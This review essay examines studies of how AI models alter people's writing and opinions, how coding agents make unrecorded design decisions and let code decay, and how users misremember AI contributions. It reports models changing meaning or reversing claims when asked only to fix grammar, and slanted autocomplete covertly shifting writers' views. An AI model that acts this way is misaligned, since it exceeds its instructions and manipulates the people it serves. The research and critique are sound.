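Writing an essay involves more choices than keeping a ledger. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares students' revisions of their own essays with AI models' revisions of the same drafts. University students wrote the 86 essays about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and each student revised their draft after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the original drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the expert's comments.

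The main measure uses embeddings. A program turns each essay into a long list of numbers, placing texts with similar content close together, so the distance between a draft and its revision roughly measures how much the content changed. The students' revisions moved their essays only a little, and in various directions. When asked simply to revise the essays, all three models moved them further and in much the same direction, into a region that contained none of the human essays. GPT-5 mini moved them the furthest and Claude Haiku the least.

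Embeddings also respond to style, so some of this distance may reflect tone more than meaning. The models cut pronouns by 40–60% and used 57–90% more adjectives, while the students typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5%. Some of the style changes also affected the argument. The models' versions relied more on statistics and logic, and less on personal experience, than the students' did. The kind of evidence an essay uses is a design decision, and a student who wanted to argue from experience might well object to the change.

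Changes in the same direction add up over many revisions, but each model revised each draft only once. Different essays changed in the same direction, so it is plausible that one essay would keep changing that way over ten revisions, but the experiment didn't test this.

Abdulhai and colleagues also report that the models significantly changed the meaning when told to revise only the grammar. This effect was much larger when the models also received the expert's comments. On one embedding, grammar revisions moved the essays by 0.033–0.042 with the comments and by 0.010–0.013 without them. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so they asked for more than the grammar instruction did, and some of the changes to the content may have been attempts to follow the expert. The results for "minimal" edits are even harder to interpret, because the prompt told the model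 to rewrite the essay at a similar length.

Even when AI edits change little on average, an individual edit can reverse a claim. One student thought that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar revision changed this reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, although the new reason supports the opposite conclusion. It also removed the "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could implement the cars efficiently. Abdulhai and colleagues write that models frequently changed conclusions, but they illustrate this with selected examples, which can't show how common such reversals are.

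### Neutral essays and borrowed criteria

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write essays on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of those 55, 28 generated less than 40% of their text with the model, including 12 who refused to generate any. The other 27 relied on it heavily. GPT-4o then classified every essay as for, against or neutral.

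The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among people who wrote without AI. This is a relative increase, so a share of 30%, for example, would rise to about 51%. The figure doesn't measure how many people's minds the model changed.

It is also unclear how much of the increase the model caused. Access to the model was random, but people chose how much to rely on it. Someone with no strong opinion about money might have been more likely both to let the model write and to accept a neutral essay. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. If the light users were neutral as often as the people without AI, the increase across the 55 would be about 34% (68.9% × 27/55). The questionnaire before the task asked about AI and writing habits but not about money, so there is no record of what the heavy users believed beforehand.

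Afterwards, the heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the people without AI did, but they were about as satisfied with them. They seem to have noticed the change in voice and accepted it, but the ratings don't show whether they noticed any change in the position their essays took. They had also let the model write much of the text from the start, so many of them had no complete draft of their own to compare it with.

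To see whether professionals are more careful, Abdulhai and colleagues examined about 18,000 reviews of 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They chose papers that each had one human review and one that detection software classified as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13. (The abstract describes the difference as a full point, which these averages contradict.) The AI-generated reviews also mentioned reproducibility and scalability more often, and clarity and relevance less often. A reviewer who has a model write the review without stating criteria may therefore let it choose them too. But the two reviews of each paper came from different people, so nobody knows which criteria the AI users would have chosen themselves.

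### How coding agents make architectural decisions

A request for a program usually leaves far more undecided than a request to revise an essay. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Without Architects*, surveyed six coding tools and identified five ways in which architectural decisions get made without anyone treating them as decisions:

- **Choice of model.** Different models tend to structure code differently, so switching models in a menu can change the architecture.
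- **Division of the work.** Some agents split a task among several sub-agents that work on separate files. The way they split it can determine the boundaries between parts of the program.
- **Defaults.** Developers can write rules that limit what an agent does. Without them, the agent falls back on patterns from its training data.
- **Templates and whole-project generation.** A template already contains a framework, a database and a login system. An agent that builds a complete project from one request makes all of these choices at once and usually records no reasons.
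- **Connections to other services.** Some tools use a common protocol to connect a program to outside services, while others tie the program to the platform that generated it. Either way, the tool has made the choice for the team.

Some of these choices are harder to notice than others. A developer who picks a template may know that it comes with a database, or could at least have checked, but has much less chance to notice a database that an agent adds halfway through a long task.

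To illustrate the effect of prompts, Konrad and colleagues used Claude Code to build three versions of a customer-service chatbot. They asked for one that answered questions from a list, one that returned its answers in a fixed data format with validation, and one that could search a knowledge base, look up accounts and pass a customer to a human. The versions had 141, 472 and 827 lines of code, in two, four and six files respectively.

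Konrad and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that prompt wording alone produced different structures for the same task, because the three prompts ask for different functions. A chatbot that looks up accounts needs code that a simple question-answerer doesn't. The parts that the short prompts didn't mention are more telling. The second version gained a system for retrying failed requests and a fallback answer, and the third gained a database to store its state. These additions may be sensible, but someone has to maintain them, and the developer may not know they exist. Konrad and colleagues present the demonstration as an illustration, not experimental proof, and suggest that future tests use prompts that prescribe less.

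### Decay over repeated changes

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when agents have to build on their own architectural choices. It contains 36 programming problems with 196 steps in total. At each step, an agent receives a new specification and the code it wrote earlier, but no record of its previous conversation. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to design the internal structure itself.

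In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches code. The first version handles only Python files. Later steps add two languages, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic fixes, and then three more languages. An agent will have to rewrite much of its first version if it tied that version closely to Python instead of designing a general way to read different languages.

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decay. What they call verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. What they call structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They give each function a mass:

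mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is roughly the number of points where a function can branch, plus one. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and four functions with a complexity of 5 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 160 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 160/240, or 67%. If the agent adds a feature by expanding the large function to a complexity of 22 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 77%. If it instead puts the feature in two new small functions like the existing ones, erosion falls to 57%, though both versions could pass the same tests.

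Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. In one of Claude Opus 4.7's programs, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight steps. It handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, and the agent never moved the repeated logic into a shared function. Such repetition helps explain how a project can end up with several versions of one definition, because a later request may change a rule in only six of the seven places it appears.

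The agents also often failed to keep their programs correct. None of the 15 models completed any problem without failing a test. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the steps. Those tests include ones from earlier steps, so one early mistake can make every later step fail. When only the newest step's tests are counted, it passed them all 28.1% of the time.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects. The agents' code had about twice the erosion of these human projects (0.68 versus 0.34) and 2.3 times the verbosity (0.44 versus 0.19). Erosion increased in only 53% of the human projects. Erosion increased about five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but this comparison is rough because each agent step adds a substantial feature to a young program, while the steps in the human projects come from sampled points in their histories and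 can be changes of any size.

Orlanski and colleagues tried a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid. With it, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps at which the model passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The code generally still got worse from step to step, although GPT 5.4's code improved over time.

This measure shows only where complexity accumulates, so it differs from Perry and Wolf's architectural erosion, which involves violations of the intended design. The agents made both the original design decisions and the later changes, so there was no person's design to violate. Still, a program with most of its logic in one 240-line function is probably harder for a person to understand or correct.

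### The same requests in two architectures

An experiment from October 2026 separates the effect of instructions from the effect of the task much better than the chatbot demonstration does. Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, had Claude Opus 4.8 make the same 60 changes, one after another, to part of a web application. Each change added or revised a business rule. The agent worked in one of two architectures:

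- In a version built with Spring, a widely used framework, the agent adds a rule by inserting a statement into an existing function.
- In a version built with OfficeFloor, the agent adds a rule by writing a new function and connecting it to the others in a separate file.

The agent worked under five conditions. In the first, it received only the change request. In the second, it also received a paragraph asking for well-structured code, and in the third, the formula that the experiment used to score structure. In the fourth, an automatic check could trigger one round of tidying after a change that scored badly. In the fifth, another AI agent reviewed each change and the original agent then acted on the review. With ten runs for every combination, the experiment produced 6,000 changes.

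Total complexity varied little, with the four main measures differing by only 7–20% across the ten combinations of architecture and condition. The instructions had more effect on where the complexity went, mainly in the Spring version.

To compare the architectures, Sagenschneider left out the AI reviewer and calculated each measure's spread, the difference between its highest and lowest averages divided by the mean. Halstead volume, a measure of the amount of code, ranged from 202,000 to 216,400 in Spring, a spread of about 7%, compared with about 6% in OfficeFloor. But on eleven measures of how complexity was arranged, the spread was 2.7 to 10 times larger in Spring. So the same sentence in a prompt can change one program's structure a lot and another's very little. An architecture that leaves an agent few places to put new code may protect a program's structure better than careful prompt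 wording.

That conclusion needs some caution, because Sagenschneider works on OfficeFloor, the experiment covers one part of one application with one model, and a stable structure isn't necessarily the right one. He does report results that don't favour his framework. The more concentrated code did better on measures of comprehension, cost and time, and on *SlopCodeBench*'s erosion measure.

Only the AI reviewer condition noticeably changed the arrangement of the OfficeFloor version, leading the agent to concentrate more of the complexity and the changes in fewer places. Strict correctness fell in most comparisons, even though the agent implemented each rule correctly at more than 99% of the steps. The reviewer received the change request and the diff, and applied its own standard of good structure. If a team didn't check such a reviewer's advice, the reviewer could introduce its own implicit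 decisions while appearing to guard against them.

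## Experiments on whether writers notice and correct changes of meaning

Writers are expected to catch unwanted changes to their meaning. To test whether they do, researchers usually show them an AI version of their opinion and let them correct it before they approve it. In the largest experiment, most writers corrected nothing, even though the text gave readers an impression of them that most had said they did not want to give.

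### Approving an AI paragraph

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, worked with 2,939 writers and 11,091 readers in the UK. The main study, in June and July 2025, had 1,501 of the writers and 10,017 of the readers. Each writer gave an opinion on three political propositions from a pool of 100, such as "The UK should mandate COVID-19 vaccinations for all eligible citizens". For each proposition, the steps were:

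1. The writer rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.
2. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o received the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph, and wrote a paragraph of its own.
3. The writer edited the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion.
4. The writer chose which paragraph they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone, or said that they liked both equally.
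5. Readers rated both paragraphs on 29 dimensions, covering the opinion, the quality of the writing, and the writer's apparent personality, emotions and background. Nobody told them that AI might be involved.

Writers edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were small. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of the 4,503 cases, and preferred their own in 15.7%. Convenience doesn't explain this preference well, because they had already written their own. In about half of the cases where they preferred the AI paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better.

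Readers judged the writers somewhat differently when they read the AI paragraphs. On scales of 0 to 100, the writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their politics, 7.8 points more confident, 9.6 points more optimistic and 3.7 points less angry. The writing seemed 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative. The odds that a reader placed the writer in a higher education bracket were 5.3 times as high. These figures are for the AI text after the writers' edits. The results held up when Röttger and colleagues analysed the unedited AI text instead, so the edits can't have corrected much of the difference.

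The writers had also rated how acceptable they would find each kind of change. On average, they gave 80.8 out of 100 to AI making their writing clearer and 35.0 to AI making their political stance seem more extreme.

Röttger and colleagues compared the readers' ratings with the writers' answers to the same questions about themselves, and found that AI assistance made readers less accurate on the whole. Some individuals may still have come across more accurately. For example, firmer prose might better represent someone with strong views and a hesitant style.

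Ratings shifted less when the model was given the writer's full paragraph. Across the 20 dimensions with a 100-point scale, the average shift was 10.5 points when the model was given only the writer's level of agreement and 10.2 when it was given the bullet points. With the full paragraph, the shift was 6.0 points when the model was told to "improve" the text and 4.8 when it was told to "rewrite" it. The full-paragraph figures are the relevant ones for a person revising a draft, because in the other conditions the model had to supply much of the argument itself.

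The finding about extremity seems to conflict with the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, in which heavy AI users wrote neutral essays more often. The difference may come from the tasks, since Röttger's writers gave the model a position to argue for, while Abdulhai's participants, who asked about money and happiness, could leave the position open. A model might argue strongly for a view it is given and present both sides otherwise, but neither experiment tested this.

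### What a general warning can rule out

Röttger and colleagues consider two possible reasons why writers approved text with effects they disliked. One is ignorance, which the researchers define as not noticing the distortions or not knowing that they can occur. The other is a trade-off, in which writers notice the distortions but accept them in exchange for something else, such as clearer prose.

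To choose between these explanations, Röttger and colleagues ran the experiment again in late 2025 with 669 new writers. Most of these writers had to acknowledge a warning before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between it and their own. Depending on the group, the warning said that AI tends to make people seem more extreme and less open to changing their minds, that it tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, or both. A control group, which saw no warning, edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred 57.8% of them to their own. None of the warnings changed either rate significantly. The researchers concluded that the writers' preference is unlikely to be explained by their not knowing that AI can distort what they write.

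This is reasonable for the second half of their definition. People who had just read that AI makes opinions seem more extreme knew that it could happen, and they approved the text anyway. But they couldn't tell from the warning which sentence had changed, or whether the paragraph had changed at all. A writer who takes the warning seriously still has to find the problem, and if she rereads the paragraph and sees nothing wrong, she will approve it as she would have without the warning. So the result can't rule out that writers failed to notice the particular change.

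The comparison could also have missed a modest effect. Each group had 154 to 185 writers, with three paragraphs each. Groups of that size gave an 80% chance of detecting a rise in editing from 23% to about 31%, and even that assumes one writer's three paragraphs are independent. A warning that led one writer in twenty to make an edit would probably have gone undetected.

A better test would plant a specific change and later point it out to the writer. Suppose a writer says the government "should consider" compulsory vaccination for care workers. The AI version improves the whole paragraph but says the government "must" introduce it. After the writer approves the text, the experimenter asks several factual questions about it, including whether it calls for compulsory vaccination or only for considering it. The answers show whether the writer registered the new claim, and the questions don't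 hint that anything is wrong.

The experimenter then shows some writers the altered sentence beside their original and lets them restore their meaning with one click while keeping the improved wording elsewhere. Other writers see a sentence that the model reworded without changing its meaning, because any sentence singled out this way might look suspect. A third group gets only a general warning. If, for example, 60% of the first group restored their meaning but only 15% of the second and 10% of the third changed anything, many writers must have objected to a change they had not noticed or had not understood. If nearly everyone answered the factual question correctly and kept the "must", the trade-off would be the better explanation.

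Even this would cover only changes confined to one place. An average rise of 4.5 points in extremity could come from a few reversed or inflated claims, or from slightly firmer verbs in every sentence. In the second case, no single sentence would account for the rise, and a writer might need to see two complete versions at different strengths to recognise the change.

### Making the AI text less extreme

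If writers don't correct a distortion, developers might be able to prevent it. Röttger and colleagues tested this between December 2025 and January 2026 with another 769 writers and 2,543 readers, using the same three models. The models worked from bullet points because this had produced the most exaggerated opinions in the main study. Without any intervention, writers seemed 7.4 points more extreme.

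The first attempt added 113 words to the prompt, which told the model about the problem, explained that most writers dislike it, and asked the model not to distort the writer's stance. The writers still seemed 6.2 points more extreme, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Asking the AI system to preserve one's meaning, probably the first thing most people would try, did not help much here.

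The second attempt, which they call reranking, worked better. The model produced ten versions of each paragraph, and software picked one. Two further models, both based on GPT-4.1 and trained on readers' ratings from the main study, made the predictions it needed. One predicted how readers would place each AI version on a scale where 50 is neutral. The other used the bullet points to predict how they would place the writer's own paragraph. For each version, the software calculated

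δ = |predicted score of the AI version − 50| − |predicted score of the writer's paragraph − 50|

A positive δ means that the AI version seems more extreme than the writer's. The software multiplied the size of δ by 0.688 if δ was positive and by 0.448 if it was negative, because more writers had objected to seeming too extreme than to seeming too moderate. It then chose the version with the smallest result.

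Suppose the writer's paragraph has a predicted score of 70, and three of the AI versions have scores of 82, 74 and 64. Their values of δ are 12, 4 and −6, which give penalties of about 8.3, 2.8 and 2.7. The software picks the version at 64, although the one at 74 is closer to the writer's position. The formula also measures only the distance from neutral, so a version at 30, which argues for the opposite side, would have a δ of zero and count as a perfect match. That is unlikely to happen when the model works from the writer's own reasons, but it shows that the method controls how strong an opinion seems without checking whether the meaning is the same.

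Reranking cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers then preferred the AI text to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. Side effects probably explain much of that drop. After reranking, AI assistance added about 27% less to the writer's apparent confidence and the text's clarity, and about 17% less to how knowledgeable the writer seemed. Readers tend to see extreme writers as more confident and clearer (correlations of 0.60 and 0.52), so it is hard to make writers seem less extreme without also making them seem less confident and clear.

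The drop in popularity is modest evidence for the trade-off explanation, because the writers evidently read closely enough to respond to a difference between versions and preferred the more forceful text. The drop doesn't show that they recognised the stronger opinion as a change from their own.

Writers may also have benefited from the AI's changes. In June 2026 Röttger and colleagues gave 802 new readers 20 pence for each of four paragraphs and let them entrust some of it to the paragraph's writer. Readers entrusted 1.56 pence more to writers of AI-assisted paragraphs than to writers of unassisted ones. In another study, with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs were more persuasive by 1.41 points out of 100. Both advantages were larger where AI had changed readers' impressions most. But AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so part of this pattern may arise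 because weak paragraphs have more room for improvement.

### Reasons for choices people did not make

Choice-blindness experiments test noticing more directly, because the experimenter knows exactly what changed and when. In Wu's version with AI text, 50 participants each read 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. On half of the trials, Wu then showed participants the chosen response alone on a new page, under a heading identifying it as their selection, and asked them for their reasons. On four trials per person, the page showed the rejected response instead.

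Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, a rate close to the 13% in the original experiment with faces. Thirty-nine of the 50 never objected at all. The reasons they gave are more informative than this headline figure:

| What the participant's reasons referred to | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The participant said that this was not the response they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Details of the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
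| Details of the response that had replaced it | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 71 | 35.5% |

The 42 trials in the third row are the clearest cases of people defending a choice they had not made. One participant was judging answers to why Lucifer is called the morning star, and had chosen the one that connected the name to Venus. The page then showed them the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised it as specific and accurate.

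In the 69 trials in the second row, people gave reasons that fitted their real choice, not the text in front of them. Wu takes this as a sign of implicit memory, or of noticing the swap without saying so. A more ordinary possibility is that they wrote their reasons from memory and barely looked at the page. In that case they had kept track of their decision but still let the wrong text stand. A person who approves an AI summary because she remembers what she meant it to say could make the same mistake.

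Twenty participants showed some awareness of the swaps but still missed most of them. Eleven objected at least once, to 18 of their 44 swaps in total. The other nine never objected but described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end. Knowing that swaps happen evidently doesn't ensure that a person catches each one, which is another reason to doubt that a general warning is enough to make people notice particular changes. But Wu counted a swap as detected only if participants mentioned it in their written reasons. Some of the nine may have noticed and kept quiet, or worked it out only when the questionnaire prompted them.

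The choices also meant little to the people who made them. The responses came from a public dataset that records which response earlier raters preferred. Participants agreed with those raters only 56.1% of the time, not far above chance, so many of the pairs must have been close calls. A researcher who has spent a week settling on a definition of dropout has much more to help them remember it. Language models also did most of the sorting of reasons into categories, although Wu had the results checked by hand.

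### When the writer's opinion moves with the text

A writer's opinion can also move toward the text. Even a writer who checks carefully will then correctly conclude that the text matches their opinion. Wu mentions signs of this in earlier choice-blindness research, where swapping people's choices between faces influenced their later choices, and reversing their political answers shifted how they intended to vote.

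Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first large experiment on this effect in AI-assisted writing, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others used an editor that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The suggestions came from GPT-3. For some participants, it had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good, and for others, that it is bad.

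People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in a given sentence that social media is good. An assistant critical of social media had a similar effect in the opposite direction. Hurried writing explains part of the effect, since people who finished in under 160 seconds followed the model most, but those who took four to six minutes were still clearly influenced.

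In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Few had noticed a slant. Of the people who probably agreed with the model already, 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, as did 30% of those who probably disagreed.

Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinions before the task, because they worried that people would then feel committed to their answers. Instead, they asked at the end what participants had thought beforehand, and the assistant had shifted these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. The effect is small, but it is a problem for anyone trying to learn what a writer originally intended by asking them later.

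Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues dealt with this weakness in a larger pair of experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education, some of them with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests. The people who saw suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the position the suggestions favoured, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. The shift also appeared in the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Another group read the model's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less, so new information can't be the whole explanation.

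The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with slanted suggestions from GPT-4 moved toward the model's positions, and the control group did not move. Warning some participants about the bias before they started did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling others immediately after they wrote. Williams-Ceci wondered whether a warning would work only if it appeared next to the biased suggestion. The Röttger experiment still needs a similar test.

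Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, called the effect "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. He and three of his co-authors also worked on the 2023 experiment, so the newer results extend its finding to more topics and a newer model but do not independently replicate it. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) says findings are mixed on whether bias passes from AI systems to the people who write with them. It cites an experiment by Baumler and Daumé in which people's stories kept their stereotypes even though the model suggested words that went against those stereotypes. The suggestions were single words, which may give a writer much less to agree with than a finished clause does.

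*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers an account of how the shift happens. The researchers interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a slanted GPT-3 assistant, playing back a recording of each session so that participants could say what they had been thinking at each point. Many described starting to form a thought, seeing a suggestion, and then considering whether they agreed with it instead of working out what they thought. The suggestions were easy to agree with. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted a series of criticisms because they "weren't wrong", and this changed the balance of the essay.

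Participants felt in control throughout because they could always reject or edit a suggestion, but they had no say in which ideas the assistant suggested. Even those who argued against a suggestion ended up writing about its topic. A warning would have made no difference to one participant, who noticed the overall change and accepted it, saying, "I have deviated from my original neutral stance, but I was fine with it."

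Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People who saw more suggestions on a topic wrote more about it, even after the researchers accounted for text accepted directly. Writers took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% faster, apparently because reading and judging suggestions used up much of the time they saved.

The same writer could have ended up on either side, depending on which assistant the experimenters assigned, so their agreement afterwards is weak evidence that they would have chosen that position without the assistant. Whether they lost anything is debatable, since some of the suggested points were sound. The possibility that writers' opinions shifted also makes the Röttger result harder to interpret. When writers said that the AI paragraph reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did, the model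 may have expressed their existing opinion more clearly, or they may have adopted the opinion in its paragraph. Asking them to rate their agreement with the proposition again after editing would help to separate these explanations.

### From one session to several months

Every writer in these experiments finished within a single session. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects, so nobody knows whether the shifts in opinion last for weeks or whether repeated exposure makes them larger. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their experiment was probably temporary. But a person who works on a project for months keeps going back to the text that influenced them.

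It is also unclear how changes add up over several revisions, because each paragraph in the Röttger experiments went through a model only once. One result suggests that some effects would level off. Writers whose paragraphs were at the 10th percentile for apparent confidence gained 18.3 points, while those at the 90th percentile gained 2.6. Some of that gap is probably statistical, since a paragraph that gets unusually low ratings by chance will tend to get higher ones the second time. Still, a text might reach the model's usual level of confidence after a revision or two and stay there, whereas a definition can change again with every request.

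Changes of meaning could become either harder or easier to notice with time. The writers judged the AI versions only minutes after finishing their own paragraphs, when they still clearly remembered what they had written. After three months, that memory will be much weaker. Writers may also start to read less carefully. One person Bhat and colleagues interviewed read the suggestions in full for about four sentences of a short essay, then began accepting them without reading to the end.

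On the other hand, nothing depended on these paragraphs. In a real project, people have more chances to discover a change, such as when a colleague asks about it or two tables don't match. Röttger and colleagues also point out that people may read AI text more carefully when their job or reputation is at stake. An experiment that ends when the writer clicks "approve" counts a change as missed even if the writer would have found it a week later. It also can't measure how much work they would have had to redo by then.

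To measure this, researchers would need to record people's design decisions before any AI system was used on the project, then follow up with the same people months later. Asking participants what they had first intended would not be reliable, because the assistant had begun to change those answers even within one session.

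## Experiments on what people remember and understand of AI-assisted work

Testing whether people remember who made a design decision is different from testing whether they understand it. Of the four main experiments on these problems, only the one by Zindulka and colleagues tests whether people remember who contributed what. The other three test what people can recall, explain or do after working with AI.

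### Remembering whose idea it was

Zindulka and colleagues asked 184 adults in the US and UK to think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and tested their memory about six days later. The experiment had three steps:

1. Participants entered five ideas, of one to three words each, for each of eight problems. For half of the problems they came up with the ideas alone. For the other half they pasted them from a chatbot running GPT-4.1-mini, and could delete words but not type their own.
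2. They wrote a sentence about each of their 40 ideas, half of them alone and half with the chatbot.
3. At the memory test, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 that were new to them. For each one, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they also said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI.

Everyone worked under all four combinations of person and chatbot. Fewer than 10% guessed beforehand that the second session would test their memory.

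| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Remembered working on it | Right about the idea's source | Right about the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | about 98% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Person | 97.3% | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | Chatbot | 94.7% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 87.9% | 79.3% | 89.2% |

These percentages are a statistical model's estimates for a typical participant. Across all four combinations, people's actual answers were right 65.8% of the time for ideas and 72.8% for sentences. The table is therefore better for comparing the combinations than for judging overall accuracy.

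When people put the chatbot's idea into their own words, they correctly remembered whose idea it was only 37.7% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so they weren't just forgetting where the idea came from, but claiming it as their own more often than not. The opposite mistake was also common. When the chatbot put a person's idea into words, people credited the chatbot with the idea about 36% of the time.

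Part of this pattern may come from the test's design. Participants saw the sentences again but not the ideas, so someone who had forgotten where an idea came from could assume that it had the same source as the sentence. That assumption is correct only when one source produced both. It would have been easy to apply, since 58% of participants said writing style could help them tell the sources apart. But they can't have relied on it completely. When the idea and the sentence had different sources, participants were right about the sentence about 80% of the time, so the assumption alone would have made them right about the idea only about 20% of the time.

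This affects the advice Zindulka and colleagues draw from the experiment, to keep the source consistent from the first idea to the finished text. A person who lets AI do both may be using a shortcut that happens to work, without remembering any more. Showing participants the ideas without the sentences would help settle this.

Using a model that separates memory from guessing, the researchers also estimated that people who recognised a solution remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time. When they had to guess, they claimed the idea as their own 57% of the time and credited the AI with the sentence 60% of the time. Design decisions are more like ideas than sentences, so people may be especially likely to mistake the AI's decisions for their own.

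Participants chose which of the chatbot's suggestions to paste, so in a sense they decided on every idea, even the ones they didn't come up with. A coding agent often both comes up with an idea and decides to use it. Zindulka and colleagues expect people to remember even less when an AI system makes decisions by itself, but they did not test this or try the experiment with code.

### Odds and accuracy

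Zindulka and colleagues report their main results as odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Compared with unaided work, the odds of being right about an idea's source were 95% lower when the chatbot had the idea and the person wrote the sentence, and 86% lower when the person had the idea and the chatbot wrote the sentence. A fall in odds can be much larger than the fall in accuracy, so these figures don't mean that people were almost never right.

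Suppose people judge 1,000 ideas of each kind at the rates in the table:

- **Person's idea, person's sentence.** They get 924 right and 76 wrong, so the odds are 924/76, or about 12.2.
- **Chatbot's idea, person's sentence.** They get 377 right and 623 wrong, so the odds are about 0.61. That is 5% of 12.2, a fall of 95%. Accuracy falls from 92.4% to 37.7%, which is 55 percentage points, or 59% of the starting figure.
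- **Person's idea, chatbot's sentence.** They get 640 right and 360 wrong, so the odds are about 1.78. That is a fall of about 85% (the reported 86% comes from unrounded figures), while accuracy falls by 28 points.

The drop in accuracy produced by a given fall in odds also depends on the starting accuracy. The odds of correctly identifying the sentence's source fell by 65% when the chatbot supplied only the idea, and accuracy fell from 91.5% to 79.0%. The same fall in odds would lower accuracy by less than 2 points if it started at 99%, and by about 24 points if it started at 50%.

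### Confidence in wrong answers

Participants' memory of an idea's source was worst when they had written a sentence about the chatbot's idea, but they were only slightly less confident in it. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence averaged 80 in that case and 85 when they had done everything alone. When they had written about the chatbot's idea, they were slightly more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. Confidence also did not predict accuracy when the idea was theirs and the chatbot had written the sentence.

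At the end, participants estimated how much they had got right. Their estimates were 12% too high for ideas and 6% too high for sentences. These are relative figures, so a person who was right about ideas on 50 of the 60 items would typically have estimated 56.

So a colleague's certainty that a rule was her own idea is weak evidence that it was. A chat history could often show whose idea it was, but Zindulka and colleagues deliberately gave participants no access to one. Their results therefore describe what people remember unaided, and a team with good records may not have to rely on memory.

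### Understanding code that an agent wrote

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested whether people understand a program they built with a coding agent. They had 54 computer science students make a web game, a five-by-five variation of noughts and crosses. They randomly gave each student one of two assistants, both based on GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the files and gave only general help with syntax, in snippets of up to five lines, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

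The students had up to 50 minutes for the game. They then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions. Another AI model, GPT-5.2, tailored the questions to each student's program, and the researchers checked samples of them. Finally, the students had 20 minutes to add features to the game, this time with only the chatbot to help them. Nobody had told the students about the questions or the extra features in advance.

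Agent users finished the original game faster and met more of its requirements, but did much worse on the questions. The gap in comprehension had a Cohen's d above 0.80, which means that the two averages were more than 0.8 standard deviations apart. Researchers conventionally call an effect of that size large. The gap varied a lot between types of question:

| What the question asked | Agent users | Chatbot users |
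|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
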